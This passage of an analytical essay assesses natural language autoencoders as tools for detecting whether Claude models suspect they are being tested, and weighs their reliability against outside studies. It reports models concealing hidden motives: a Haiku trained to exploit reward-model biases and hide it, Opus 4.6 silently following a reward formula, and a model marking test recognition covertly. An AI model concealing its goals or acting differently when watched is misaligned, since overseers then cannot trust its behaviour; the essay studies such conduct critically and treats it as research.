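4. Count the transcript as "aware" if at least one of the 50 descriptions gets a positive grade.

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time. This suggests that the grader interprets descriptions much as people do, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

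Since one positive grade out of 50 is enough, even rare errors could matter. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, and these errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78% of transcripts from ordinary use. Its actual error rate on such transcripts must be far lower, as the results for real use show. Some of these rates come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method:

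| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test for destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected anything. Overall, the rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion.

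To check for false positives, the researchers read the two Claude Code transcripts, out of 50, that had been flagged. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had identified the topic correctly, but a model can discuss tests without believing that it is in one. The researchers treated this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified is clearly above this range, but rates of 6% or 7% on other evaluations could be noise.

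The method also misses suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA measure detected it. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions taken right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. So a low score is poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

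### Making the model more or less suspicious

Comparing tests with real use is one way to vary the belief. The researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations. They built the vector from the difference between the activations for a prompt that announced a test and those for a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the NLA measure and subtracting the vector lowered it.

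In another check, the researchers asked Claude to make the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab and wanted help with the result. The NLA measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The measure therefore moved in the predicted direction each time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that it shows how strongly the model holds the belief. A rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model is 26% confident that it is being tested, and they would have got a different rate by sampling 10 tokens or 200.

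In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that these results reveal a state that tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object that the results do not show that this state is a belief about being in a test. A state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes in the same way.

Steering seems to answer part of this objection, because the vector came from prompts that differed in whether they announced a test. But if the researchers recorded the activations while adding the vector, the NLA may just have described what they had put in. NLAs can do this, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses it as a test, injecting vectors for 58 concepts and checking whether the descriptions mention them. If that happened here, the steering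 result would show that the NLA can detect a representation of a test when one is present, but not that one is present without steering.

### Editing a description to change the answer

The edit that replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" may have worked only because the new rhyme was in the edited description. A second experiment avoids this problem.

The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with and without a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did.

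The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions for one token at the end of the formula and steered the model with the difference, as they had done with the rhyme. The model became much more likely to give an odd number. Steering with a random vector had less effect. All the answers were still numbers, so the edit hadn't just disrupted the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld suggest the weaker interpretation that the added vector works like a new instruction stating that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

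The weaker interpretation seems right to me, but the edit still seems to rule out the possibility that the verbalizer and reconstructor agreed on swapped meanings, as in the example where "cooking" stood for dogs. If "rewarded" had stood for a penalty, changing it to "penalized" should have produced more even numbers. The reconstructor therefore seems to use these words in roughly their ordinary sense.

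The result is also fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt and with the size of the reward. The researchers report that the setup doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model, so outsiders would have trouble checking even the behaviour that the edit was supposed to change.

### Looking for a planted motive

Researchers can plant a fault in a model so that they know the right answer in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models (models that score answers during training), such as favoring chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

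An auditing agent, built on another Claude model, had to find the motive behind Haiku's odd behaviour. It succeeded if it discovered that Haiku knew about these biases and was exploiting them. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

The NLA had trained only on generic text, which included none of the documents about the study. However, its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained information about the study. When a description mentioned the study, that information might have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. An auditor can use the clue in either case, but the description is an accurate reading of the activation only in the first.

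The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers trained this NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same kind of model had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA trained two thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

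Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompt. For example, they asked Gemma-3-27B about a function called with the values 10 and 2, whose results range from 2 to 11. When the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", the model claimed a range of 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made this error in only 1 of 30.

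Another model then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions over the transcript alone. This held for both models whose behaviour it had to predict, and also with predictors from other companies.

The tools affected individual predictions, but misleading cases offset the helpful ones. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. So an NLA may help an auditor notice that a model represents a certain concept without helping to predict what the model would do if the prompt were different.

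### When two checks make the same mistakes

How much confidence we should take from agreement depends on whether the checks fail on the same cases. Suppose two methods each answer a yes/no question wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If they always fail together, both are wrong in 20%. In general, if r is the correlation between their errors,

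P(both wrong) = 0.04 + 0.16r

| Correlation of errors (r) | Both wrong | The methods agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the methods always agree, but the second adds nothing because one method alone would also be right 80% of the time. Frequent agreement can therefore be a sign that two checks share their errors.

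Methods that read the same activations are likely to share some errors. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) identified prompt format as a possible source of such errors. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chatbot requests. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as benchmark questions. This fell to 7.2% after the probe was trained on data that included both kinds of prompt in both formats.

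The second probe may not have learned to detect tests either. It classified all of its informal "test" examples as tests, although these were opening lines from a set of dialogues and contained little to suggest a test. It may instead have learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from.

The same problem complicates the results of *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which reports that probes detected evaluation in six open models, with a best AUROC above 0.7 in each. In one model family, the signal was present before any assistant training, which would make sense if the probes were partly detecting the kind of text the model was reading.

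An NLA could make the same mistake as these probes. Suppose a student pastes a multiple-choice homework question into a chatbot. The probe and the NLA might both indicate that the model suspects it is being tested, when its activations represent only the question's format. Making a benchmark question more realistic wouldn't expose this error, because that changes the format too.

A model could also suspect a test because of the benchmark format, so the format and the suspicion aren't always competing explanations. To separate them, researchers could keep the format but add convincing evidence that a real user needs the answer. If the descriptions still mentioned a test just as often, they would probably be tracking the format.

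By this standard, the faulty training data is the most independent check Anthropic used. The attribution graph comes next, because it uses a different method but the same model's activations. The reconstructor is probably the least independent check on what the verbalizer writes, because the two train together. Yet *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes the reconstruction score as the main criterion users of these NLAs apply.

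Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor can be used to check a description, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned different descriptions into activations, and the test picked the description whose activation was closest to the real one. It picked the NLA's own description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a copy of the NLA's description in which another model had changed a single claim to something that wasn't in the conversation, the test picked the original only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 35 conversations the result isn't clearly better than that.

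Denamganaï treats the original description as the true one, which is doubtful because Lek and colleagues found that most claims from Anthropic's NLA for this model have no support in the text. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims. The result still shows that changing one claim hardly affects the reconstruction, so a good reconstruction can't confirm that any particular sentence is true.

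### Tests outside Anthropic

Anthropic developed the NLA, applied it to its own model and chose which cases to publish. I found no outside replication of the Opus 4.6 results from 2026. Outsiders don't have Claude's activations, so they have had to test the methods on open models. The work of Karvonen and colleagues isn't fully independent, because several of them also worked on the original NLA paper. That makes their negative result more convincing, since they had no obvious motive to find that their own tool didn't help.

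Bazzani and Mossing also have ties to Anthropic, and their results are mixed. They used documents for which a fact about the author was known, such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B usually identified these facts better from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the documents themselves. The descriptions therefore seem to contain information that the model has but can't readily report.

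In another test, the researchers removed a misleading hint and ran the question again to check whether the hint had caused the wrong answer. NLAs got better at detecting the hint's influence during the first 100 training steps, but not afterwards. On some other tests, scores fell with further training even as reconstruction continued to improve.

Donnelly and colleagues, at research institutes in Tübingen, ran the closest outside test of whether such methods can detect suspicion. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in words. This gave them a label for each prompt, which Anthropic's researchers lacked.

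The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and in 14.8% of answers to ordinary user prompts. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers, or 94.3% when the instructions included notice of an evaluation. The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it wrote the symbol. They used linear probes, activation oracles and a method that translates activations into likely words, but none was consistently better than guessing.

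This result is a warning about the methods, but it doesn't prove that they fail on other models. The researchers built the methods on the original Qwen model so that the methods couldn't learn what the symbol meant, and the extra training may have changed the activations too much for the methods to work. The model may also have recognised some tests only after the point where the researchers read its activations. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test an NLA. Someone could now train one for this model and check whether its descriptions mention a test when the prompt leads the model to produce the symbol.
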